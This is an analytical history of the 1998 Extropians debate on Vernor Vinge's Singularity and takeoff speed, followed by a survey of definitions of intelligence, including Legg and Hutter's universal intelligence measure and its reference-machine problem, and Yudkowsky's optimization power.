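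Hanson's history of the world economy also separates the idea of a Singularity from steady acceleration. He found that output over the last two million years fits three periods of constant exponential growth, which seem to match hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the first period, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. The growth rate rose little within each period but jumped between them. Bostrom calculated that another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. On this model, several singularities in the phase-transition sense have already happened.

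The models' conclusions can also depend heavily on the choice of curve. Theodore Modis collected major turning points in evolution and history and fitted an S-shaped curve to them that put the present about halfway through. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Sandberg warned that such lists are easy to bias, because people remember recent events better and may pick events that suit them. One forecast he reviewed, in which fundamental shifts in human thinking converge on 2053, rests on five data points.

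Sandberg's firmest finding was that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also thought growth would be extremely fast if people could copy skilled minds cheaply, as they could with AI. But almost all the models he found concern technology, population or the economy. The only one he matched to the prediction horizon describes prices that become so chaotic that small errors in the data ruin a forecast. It does not involve smarter minds. For the intelligence explosion he reported "a notable lack of models", and suggested that this might be the most important and hardest problem in the subject. People who feared an explosion therefore could not rely on Kurzweil's graphs and needed an account of what intelligence is and how it would improve itself.

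## What happened when Robin Hanson tried to hold a debate to one definition?

In July 1998 Bryan Moss asked the other subscribers to the Extropians list what the Singularity was. He kept reading about it there and had picked up three scenarios: population growth going to infinity, AI speeding up the design of better computers, and a superintelligence emerging from the Internet. Some people also used the word to mean a horizon beyond which nobody could predict anything. Moss doubted all three scenarios and wasn't sure he understood the idea.

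Two months later Robin Hanson tried to avoid this problem by asking people to examine only Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity. If everyone criticised the same author's claims, the discussion might go deep enough to make progress, and Vinge could explain what he had meant.

### The plan

Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list that he had invited 34 people, including himself, to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's writings. Thirteen of them wrote something. Vinge would answer in writing, and then anyone on the list could join two weeks of open discussion, starting on 6 September. When a subscriber asked whether his students could take part, Hanson replied that he wanted deeper criticism than the list usually produced, and had not arranged a chance to meet the author.

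Hanson invited I. J. Good, who had first argued for an intelligence explosion, but Good did not send a comment. The AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong did not comment either.

In his opening post, *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked people to concentrate on a few central issues and to make their claims clear before getting far into debating them. The plan also needed Vinge to be available, but Hanson had already passed on Vinge's warning that his university work might make him "slow and/or brief" (*Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson, 1998).

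Some of the thirteen comments had already strayed from Vinge's concept. The novelist Damien Broderick called the event "the Spike". Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on who is looking. Peter McCluskey wanted to rename the Singularity "the transcendence" or "the transcension", because he thought the mathematical word encouraged apocalyptic thinking. But Anders Sandberg was already using "Transcension" for the version he thought most likely to stop people thinking. Sandberg's comment was mostly about whether new technology would widen the gap between rich and poor groups. Damien Sullivan sent in an old reply to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky defined the Singularity by runaway positive feedback and said his first allegiance was to it and not to humanity.

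### Three critics and what they attacked

Hanson found two essential claims in Vinge's writings. One was the intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds create still smarter minds faster. Hanson thought that people who believed this often imagined an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, and relied on the hidden assumption that the job never gets harder.

Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings depends on the same assumption. If each 1% improvement is 1% harder than the last, every improvement takes equally long and growth is only exponential. If each is 2% harder, each takes longer than the last and the percentage growth rate falls.

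Hanson expected the job to get harder because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Average IQ scores had risen a lot over the previous century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law. These examples are good evidence that returns can diminish, but weaker evidence about AI, because none of the students or engineers could redesign their own brains.

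He also argued that a smarter or faster mind makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises the world's output once but does not necessarily make it keep growing at a higher rate. However, in a June 1998 paper, which he summarises in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he wrote that historical trends suggested the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about another 150 years.

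Hanson also attacked the idea of an event horizon, in particular Vinge's statement that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can and already know a good deal about minds in general. Groups of people also understand and manage things that no single member could. He therefore expected our view of the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities" rather than end abruptly. His argument is a good reason to think that people could follow an explanation of how a superhuman mind works, but a weaker reason to think that they could predict what it would do.

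Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, accepted that people would build human-level AI. He doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow, and doubted even more that it would transform the world within days or weeks. He argued that an AI that thought like a person but much faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence, but they had not worked out how to make anyone much smarter. Even a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity seemed to improve. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning impressive acceleration with no sudden break.

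More's second argument does not depend on the first. Superintelligence could arrive overnight and still take decades to change the economy. This would count against a hard takeoff only if the AI needed slow human institutions. Vinge doubted that it would. He told Gregory Benford, a fellow novelist who had made a similar point, that superhuman minds would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure.

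Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, argued that Vinge's Singularity required three separate hypotheses. The first was that AI would come to dominate every area in which human superiority had mattered. Nielsen found this highly questionable, since very intelligent beings may not want to dominate. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can also both claim to be Earth's dominant species, because they mostly don't compete for the same things.

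His second hypothesis was that nobody could make predictions about a world with such AI. Nielsen replied that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American election, people could not be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but they could say it was very likely. The third hypothesis, which he called "defeatist", was that future technology would achieve anything the laws of physics allow, so there was no point in predicting it. Nielsen objected that people still had a lot to learn about what those laws allow. In 1982, for example, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, a limit that also applies to a superintelligence.

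Nielsen's second and third points are strong objections to the event horizon. His first is weaker against Vinge, because superhuman minds could make the future hard to understand without dominating everything. Nielsen admitted that the limits he could name were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economics.

### Vinge's written replies

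Vinge answered all thirteen commenters before the open discussion began. He warned that the scenarios in his replies were not consistent with each other. His starting propositions were that superhuman intelligence appears to be "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

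These statements are much weaker than the ones Hanson and Nielsen had attacked. They keep the superhuman minds of the 1993 essay but leave out machines improving themselves, the speed of change, and whether AI would dominate. Vinge also told three of the commenters that he did not mean anything would become infinite. He agreed with McCluskey that this false suggestion was probably the greatest weakness of the word "Singularity".

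Vinge partly agreed with Hanson about "unknowable", admitting that he had no "killer argument" against him. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that people could not understand superhuman minds, but he thought the milder claim was still very credible, and he had been moving towards a view like Hanson's for five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition because so much was going on beneath it. Hanson had also asked him to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the world after the Singularity. Vinge did not rebuke anyone, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

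He was less helpful on speed. He told More that he thought the transition would be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He argued by analogy with the past. Natural selection tries out designs in the real world, while humans can first imagine what would happen, so they adapt far faster. Computers will run such simulations faster than brains can, so progress should speed up again.

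Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in software. Vinge would bet on this outcome if programmers kept to conventional, deterministic engineering, but he thought the Singularity was probably on its way if the most powerful systems began to look more like animals than engineered products. He called this a guess, but it was more testable than either of his two propositions.

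### From "unknowable" to timing

On 7 September Hanson accepted Vinge's milder wording. Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and he saw little to object to in "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson now thought the central issue was timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might create a world we cannot imagine if they had a billion years to do it, but Vinge seemed to expect superhuman AI within decades and an almost unimaginable world a few years later.

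Hanson read Vinge's analogy about simulations as a claim that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

In the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too weak to matter. Their total power was small compared with that of all human brains, but in a few decades it would be much larger, and then progress could speed up. Hanson answered that even if the economy grew as fast as computing power, it would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. It would still be about three times as fast as the 6.3-year doubling Hanson estimated for the industrial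 era.

Finney also improved on the goldfish comparison. He wrote that insects do not understand people, but a butterfly that avoids large animals in effect correctly predicts that some humans would try to catch it. People might likewise predict the few things about posthumans that matter most to human beings. The butterfly example fits the milder claim, since a mind can be beyond our understanding and still be predictable in some ways.

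Finney and Hanson were having roughly the discussion Hanson had planned, with a stated claim, evidence against it and a reply. But Hanson could only guess at what Vinge had meant about speed, and Vinge was not there to correct him.

### Vinge's concept or Earth's Singularity?

By 11 September the discussion was spreading to other ideas of the Singularity again. John Clark, another subscriber, asked what would happen if AI made small discoveries at an astronomical rate, and added that nanotechnology or quantum computers might also lead to a Singularity. Hanson replied that many people expected big, fast change, but "few seem to agree on what that is or why they think that". He had tried to focus everyone on Vinge, the person most associated with the word, but too many still preferred their own concepts, which he would gladly discuss in a few weeks. He said he had not answered Bostrom's argument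 about uploading (copying a human brain into a computer) because Vinge had disavowed it, and he supposed he should stop answering Yudkowsky too.

Yudkowsky didn't see the problem. He wrote that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, so somebody had to supply a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. People could debate the Singularity in a particular novel or the behaviour of a particular AI design, he thought, but without such details they would only trade analogies.

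Hanson answered that supplying the details was Vinge's job. If Vinge could not or would not do it, Hanson would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not backed up his vision with a coherent analysis. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant. He had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

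An hour later Yudkowsky said that they disagreed about the subject itself. He said Hanson was discussing a concept in Vinge's mind, while he was discussing "a real event that happens to a civilization", which Vinge had noticed rather than invented. Yudkowsky argued that everyone in the debate had access to facts about Earth, but could learn what Vinge thought only if Vinge spent a lot of time explaining it, and that even a perfect account of Vinge's thoughts would teach people little about the future.

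Much of this is right. Even if Hanson had shown that Vinge's reasoning was poor, people would still have needed to know whether superhuman AI was coming and how quickly. An author's authority over a word doesn't extend to the thing it describes. Yudkowsky's case gained more support the next day, when Finney pointed out that the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seemed to come from technology that joined people into a group mind rather than from AI. Yudkowsky agreed that Vinge's earlier stories were about enhancing human intelligence, though he expected a real Singularity to come from AI. So even a reader who relied only on Vinge would have found more than one concept of the Singularity.

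But "Earth's Singularity" did not have a clear meaning either. Nobody in 1998 could point to the Singularity the way astronomers can point to a comet, so people had to say what would count as one before they could argue about it. Yudkowsky himself offered a definition in the same message, listing unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence, changes in the basic rules and positive feedback.

Yudkowsky called his version an instance of Vinge's, and said that any flaw in it would probably be a flaw in every version. The first claim helps his case, because a good argument for his scenario would also support Vinge's broader one. The second claim is doubtful. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on a few "big wins", or single insights that make a mind much smarter. If AI instead needed thousands of small insights over fifty years, Yudkowsky's scenario would fail, but people could still end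 up with superhuman minds whose progress they found hard to understand.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's method is how he handled More's objection. In *Singularity Analysis*, a long response to the debate, Yudkowsky (1998) called it the best objection anyone had raised, because it could be answered with facts about AI and the mind. He described an AI by its intelligence, its computing power and the efficiency of its software. A smarter AI can write more efficient software, which makes it smarter still, unless the gains shrink so fast that it gets stuck.

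More's doubt then becomes a question about where an AI would stall. Yudkowsky even found a new argument for More's side. Nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence, so perhaps something stops minds at that level. He answered that people cannot rewire their own brains, so their limits tell us little about a system that can rewire itself. He expected an AI to stall somewhere below human level and then quickly surpass it, but he said several times that More could be right.

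This gave the two men something definite to disagree about, which the question "Will there be a Singularity?" had not. But as Yudkowsky had admitted on the list, his conclusions would be irrelevant if the Singularity came from brain enhancement instead of the kind of AI he described.

### "O.K. Uncle"

Vinge finally wrote to the list on 16 September, in a message that Hanson forwarded. He said past discussions of his work had usually spread to quite different topics, and he repeated the two propositions from his written replies. He said the posthuman world was "not at all specified or restricted" beyond these propositions. He added that he liked to speculate about it and that his speculations often conflicted.

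Vinge then listed three possibilities: no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. His best guess was a very hard takeoff from networks of many small computing processes. He ranked no Singularity second, on the grounds that programmers would fail to manage complexity. Enhanced human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a single organism. An audience member at a 1982 AI conference had told him that Metaman had happened centuries ago.

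Vinge also denied that he had written off Bostrom's uploading scenario, although he joked that Hanson might know what he had said better than he did. Hanson had declined to discuss uploading because he thought Vinge had rejected it, so his effort to keep to Vinge's concept had excluded a scenario that Vinge was willing to include.

About half an hour after forwarding the message, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had wrongly assumed that Vinge's concept and analysis were specific enough to hold people's attention. Vinge's "singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would change afterwards, but these were not part of his concept, and he was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

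Hanson was right that a debate about speed could not make much progress if Vinge would not defend his views on it. But Hanson's summary left out the claim that progress would become harder to understand, which he had accepted nine days earlier. He was also a little too quick to remove timing from the concept entirely. Vinge's first proposition still refers to "another few years" of technical progress, which is a rough claim about dates, though only about when superhuman intelligence would become plausible. Hanson's original assumption was reasonable, because the 1993 essay described a runaway process and gave a range of dates, and readers could expect Vinge to argue for them.

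### After the concession

Some participants responded with more definitions. Mike Lorrey proposed that the Singularity is the limit of what anyone can imagine at a given time. People see further as they become smarter, so they never reach it. On 19 September Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might regard it as a horizon, but he preferred the word "Singularity". He thought "horizon" made the change sound like earlier ones that people had coped with easily, and suggested that the same person would still be there afterwards. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which it would be odd to describe as someone merely moving along to better things. Later writers nevertheless classified his view as "event horizon".

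On 18 September, Hanson, no longer bound to Vinge's concept, took up an argument of Yudkowsky's that he called the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. In this argument, computers do the research, and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the one before. Hanson asked why, if more thinking shortens the doubling time, adding researchers had not already shortened it. He argued that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that nobody would expect that time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled next year.

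Hanson's objection was the sort of detailed criticism he had wanted from the start, but Yudkowsky replied that the series illustrated positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario. Yudkowsky then based his forecast on his own ability. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could create a transhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Hanson had no way to test that. He had now asked two people for an argument about speed, and neither had given him one they would defend in detail.

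In one of the selected posts, Yudkowsky parodies the debate in the style of the King James Bible and makes fun of everyone, including himself. Each man sees the Singularity "after the profession of he who saw it": Vinge the mathematician sees models break down; Hanson the economist sees a rapid but knowable change; and Yudkowsky the "cognitive engineer" sees intelligence as the source of all power. This fairly describes much of what happened, though Yudkowsky also assumes that they were all looking at the same thing.

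Hanson reported that the official discussion had ended on the night of Saturday 19 September, a day earlier than the date on his index page, and hoped that it had "helped somewhat". It had helped, since readers could now find Vinge's denial that anything would become infinite, his milder version of "unknowable", and two short propositions that separated the speed of change from the arrival of superhuman minds. However, most of this came from the written comments and replies before the open discussion started. The two weeks on the list mainly showed how little Vinge had committed himself to about speed, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky were still debating in 2008.

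The clarifications also did not spread far. Chislenko (1998) announced the issue to the list in November, when *Extropy Online* published the comments, Vinge's replies and a selection of the posts. Although he had written one of the thirteen comments, he asked readers whether development would "reach an infinite speed around 2030" or only outrun human understanding. In 2013 Hanson's debate reappeared as a chapter of the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, credited to eight of the thirteen commenters but not to Yudkowsky.

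## What did people mean by "intelligence"?

In his 1998 argument against an intelligence explosion, Hanson imagined an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. A 1% step only makes sense on a scale that covers both people and machines, and psychology has no such scale. People in these debates used "intelligence" to mean a test score or the general ability behind it, humanlike performance, speed at solving problems, learning with limited knowledge and computing power, or success at achieving goals. A system can rank high in one sense and low in another, as a pocket calculator does because it is faster at arithmetic than any person but cannot learn.

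### Test scores and human-level performance

In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet created the first modern intelligence test, a set of 30 short tasks such as counting coins and naming parts of the body. Psychologists later turned children's results into an "intelligence quotient", or IQ, by estimating the age at which a typical child would do as well, dividing it by the child's real age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120.

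This method never worked for adults. Legg and Hutter explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that modern tests instead fit people's scores to a bell curve with an average of 100. On the usual American version, a score of 115 means that someone did better than about 84% of the comparison group, not that they have 15% more intelligence than average, so IQ cannot express Hanson's 1% step.

Some psychologists use "intelligence" to mean the ability behind test scores. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and Charles Spearman called this pattern the *g* factor, for general intelligence. Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter thought this definition was more serious than it sounds, because if intelligence is not the ability to do any particular task, the abstract puzzles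 in a test may be the most concrete way to identify it.

IQ tests give stable results for humans and predict how well people do at school, but they work less well for machines. Someone could write one program for number sequences, another for patterns of shapes and a third for verbal analogies, and the combination might get a respectable IQ while being what *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) calls "next to useless" at everything else. Unlike a child, a computer could be just a bundle of programs for answering test questions, and testers have to allow for that.

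"Human-level" performance had two meanings. One came from Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Legg and Hutter objected that this tests humanness rather than intelligence, since a machine would have to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. In one such contest, a judge mistook a woman for a computer because she knew too much about Shakespeare. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, an October 2008 blog post, where he argued that something indistinguishable from a bird will certainly fly, but that this doesn't help anyone design an aeroplane.

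The other meaning appears in forecasts of "human-level AI", a machine that does most mental tasks as well as a person, by any method. Because this is a threshold rather than a scale, people can use it to judge when a machine has caught up with them, but not how far ahead it is a year later.

### Speed and learning

The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution among what looks like an immense number of possibilities. Speed is easy to measure, and it matters for Yudkowsky's argument about ever-shorter doublings, in which the researchers keep the same minds and only think faster. But speed cannot be all there is to intelligence. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, reposted an old essay of Yudkowsky's for discussion, a reader, Richard Kennaway, pointed out that speeding up a desk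 calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

Pei Wang, who develops an AI reasoning system called NARS, has defined intelligence since the 1990s as the ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that already knows the answer, or has time to check every possibility, does not need intelligence in this sense. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) uses S(t) for how well a system solves problems at time t, and calls this "skill". Wang says that the slope, S′(t), which is how fast the system is improving, is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

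Suppose one program scores 90 on a set of problems every month, while another starts at 10 and gains 5 points a month. The first is more skilled until month 16, when their scores are equal. By Wang's definition, the second is more intelligent throughout, and an ordinary program that never changes has no intelligence, however hard the problems it solves. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then stops, so its intelligence by this definition falls to zero.

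Wang supports this with the old formula for IQ, which divided mental age by real age and so measured how fast a child's abilities had grown. Modern tests have dropped that formula, which weakens the argument. But people of the same age start from similar abilities, so whoever scores highest has probably also learned fastest. This inference fails for computers, because a program can score highly as soon as someone installs it.

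Legg and Hutter rejected limited resources as part of the definition. They argued that if every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human, and argued that nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by the resources a system saves, as some of Yudkowsky's readers would later do. It is less effective against Wang, who was describing the conditions under which a system has to learn and did not rate systems as more intelligent for using fewer resources.

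Wang also warned that people who mean different things by intelligence cannot usefully compare how intelligent their systems are. He distinguished five aims of AI projects: copying the structure of the brain, imitating human behaviour, solving hard practical problems, reproducing a list of mental functions, and following a general principle of rationality. A brain simulation and a champion Go program could each achieve its own aim, so anyone ranking them on one scale would first have to decide which aim counts.

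### Legg and Hutter's 71 definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own. They believed it was the largest and best-referenced collection available. They had gathered the definitions over several years and asked readers to email them more. They credited psychologists for definitions that encyclopedias had taken from them and tried to trace dictionary definitions to their original source, but had not yet found the exact reference for a few quotations.

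They drew three common features from the list. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment. It relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal. It also depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features in the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

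Many of the definitions fit this easily. The psychologist David Wechsler wrote of acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment, and the AI researcher David Fogel of behaviour that meets goals "in a range of environments". Others fit only with some interpretation. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and V. A. C. Henmon as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge someone already has. Legg and Hutter replied that Terman still had to define "abstract thinking", and asked whether Henmon would call a library intelligent. They treated learning, reasoning and understanding as abilities that help an agent succeed, so their definition covers these without naming them.

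This is a sensible way to find one definition that covers most of the others, but it does not show that the experts agreed. Legg and Hutter did not count how many definitions had each feature. Someone who reasons brilliantly about abstract problems but achieves little would be intelligent by Terman's definition and much less so by theirs. They had published a version of their formal measure by 2006 and had derived it from Hutter's earlier theory of an ideal agent, so the collection of definitions was a justification for the formula rather than its source.

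Muehlhauser and Salamon later cited the pair for the claim that definitions across the cognitive sciences "converge" on achieving goals in many environments. But Yudkowsky, discussing the same list in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, dismissed the dictionaries' and psychologists' definitions as "mere black boxes containing human parts" and found only some of the AI researchers' definitions close to his own. He was too harsh on the psychologists, since Wechsler's definition, for example, could apply to a machine almost unchanged.

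### The formula

To turn their definition into mathematics, Legg and Hutter described an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. They included the reward because a tester cannot explain a task to a dog or most machines, but can reward them for doing it correctly.

One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and switch.

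The intelligence of an agent π, which they write as the Greek letter upsilon, is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each action, after any possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
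- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, so they reward a preference for simple patterns.

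Legg and Hutter defined V as an expected reward to exclude luck. In another of their examples, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes one by one and hands over each note if you say "yes". You don't know that he will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. Someone too slow to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive, but that would not make them more intelligent.

The formula gives plausible results for simple machines. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it fails in nearly every environment except chess. A crude program that records which actions were followed by rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights each one as the formula does, and picks the action with the highest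 expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate K for every environment, so people can only estimate the scores. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would rank, and thought some learning programs might outscore humans because much of the human brain is specialised for our own senses.

### A toy case

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits. Their weights are 2<sup>−1</sup> = 1/2 and 2<sup>−3</sup> = 1/8. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one. Agent B's expected rewards are 0.2 and 1.0.

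| Agent | Simpler environment (weight 1/2) | More complex environment (weight 1/8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125 | 0.4625 |
| B | 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 | 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.225 |

A is about twice as intelligent as B. Swapping the complexities, so that the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 1, lowers A's total to 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.1625 and raises B's to 0.2 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/2 = 0.525. B is now more than three times as intelligent as A, although both agents behave as before. With equal weights B would also have scored higher, averaging 0.6 to A's 0.5, so A's lead in the table comes entirely from the weights.

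The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A description of chess would take only a few bits in a language with a built-in chess command. Legg and Hutter therefore had to choose a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program and that determines which programs count as short.

Mathematicians usually don't worry about this choice, because a short translator program lets one machine run programs written for another. Changing machines therefore lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter in measuring the complexity of a long book. But in Legg and Hutter's formula each extra bit halves a weight, so a translator of c bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>c</sup>. In the toy case, a change of two bits in each program was enough to reverse the ranking.

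### Can the reference machine decide the ranking?

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in their original paper. They wrote that the relative intelligence of agents "can change if we change our reference machine", suggested using only very simple machines, and expected the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But in the same paper they listed "objective" among the measure's virtues, because it did not depend on any subjective criteria.

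The computer scientist Hibbard (2008) published an early version of the objection, showing that the measure is biased unless people restrict the choice of reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the stronger point that someone can pick a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in any single environment they choose.

Legg and Joel Veness replied to Hibbard with an experiment in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They accepted that bad reference machines exist but thought that a fairly simple and natural one would give sensible results. They took a simple machine, generated random programs on it to serve as environments, and tested agents in them. The results matched the theory's predictions, and several small changes to the machine made no important difference. They found this encouraging because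 it was the first and only machine they had tried, so they had not searched for one that worked. They admitted that it was a single data point. Testing small changes to one machine also gives little evidence about a very different one.

Hutter himself helped prove how bad the problem could be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), he and Leike used a slightly different version of the measure and concluded that it is "entirely subjective".

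One of their proofs starts from the fact that AIXI must take some first action. In one possible environment, that action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A program can describe this environment, so there is a reference machine on which the environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

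They also showed that a suitable machine can give almost the highest possible score to any strategy that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing". They used an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from the favoured strategy. Such a machine can be similar to an ordinary one by the usual standard. In one of their constructions, a translator of about ten bits is enough to run an ordinary machine's programs on the rigged one, though ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

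Leike and Hutter called these machines unnatural and hoped that someone would find a natural one. One idea was to require short translators in both directions between a new machine and a trusted one, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine. Markus Müller had tried to find a natural machine by how easily each one simulates the others, but the method gave no answer.

The proofs show that the formula alone does not rank agents, so the claim that the measure is objective was wrong. Choosing one ordinary machine over another might still make little difference to how two ordinary agents compare. The proofs don't rule this out, and the 2011 experiment is weak evidence for it.

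*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different problem, which is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A 100-bit program is about twelve typed characters long. Legg and Hutter deliberately favoured simple environments. But people who worried about AI wanted to know what a machine could do in the actual world, with its laboratories, companies and armies, and that ability might hardly affect the machine's score.

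### Yudkowsky's optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, published on Overcoming Bias in October 2008, Yudkowsky measured the result that an agent achieves. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's own preferences. Count how many are at least as good as the one that actually happened, and work out what share of the total they are. The smaller the share, the more "optimization power" the agent has shown. He expressed it in bits:

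optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets the best one, its optimization power is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If it gets the eighth best, eight outcomes are at least as good, so its optimization power is log₂ (1,024/8) = 7 bits. Each additional bit halves the proportion of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent got. Yudkowsky used logarithms because real achievements are so improbable by chance. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

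The measure is a share of outcomes and needs only a ranking of them. Yudkowsky had considered using an agent's average utility, where utility is a number for how good the agent finds an outcome. But multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five doesn't change what it prefers, so utilities can't be used to compare agents with different goals. A share of outcomes allows that comparison, at least in principle, and can also show that a machine is good at something its makers never wanted.

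Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he distinguished from optimization power. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which can steer a chess game towards victory but can do nothing about a power cut. Yudkowsky also wanted to count creative shortcuts. He observed that in real life an opponent can take your queen off the board with his hand, or shoot you, which a definition based on skill at chess would miss.

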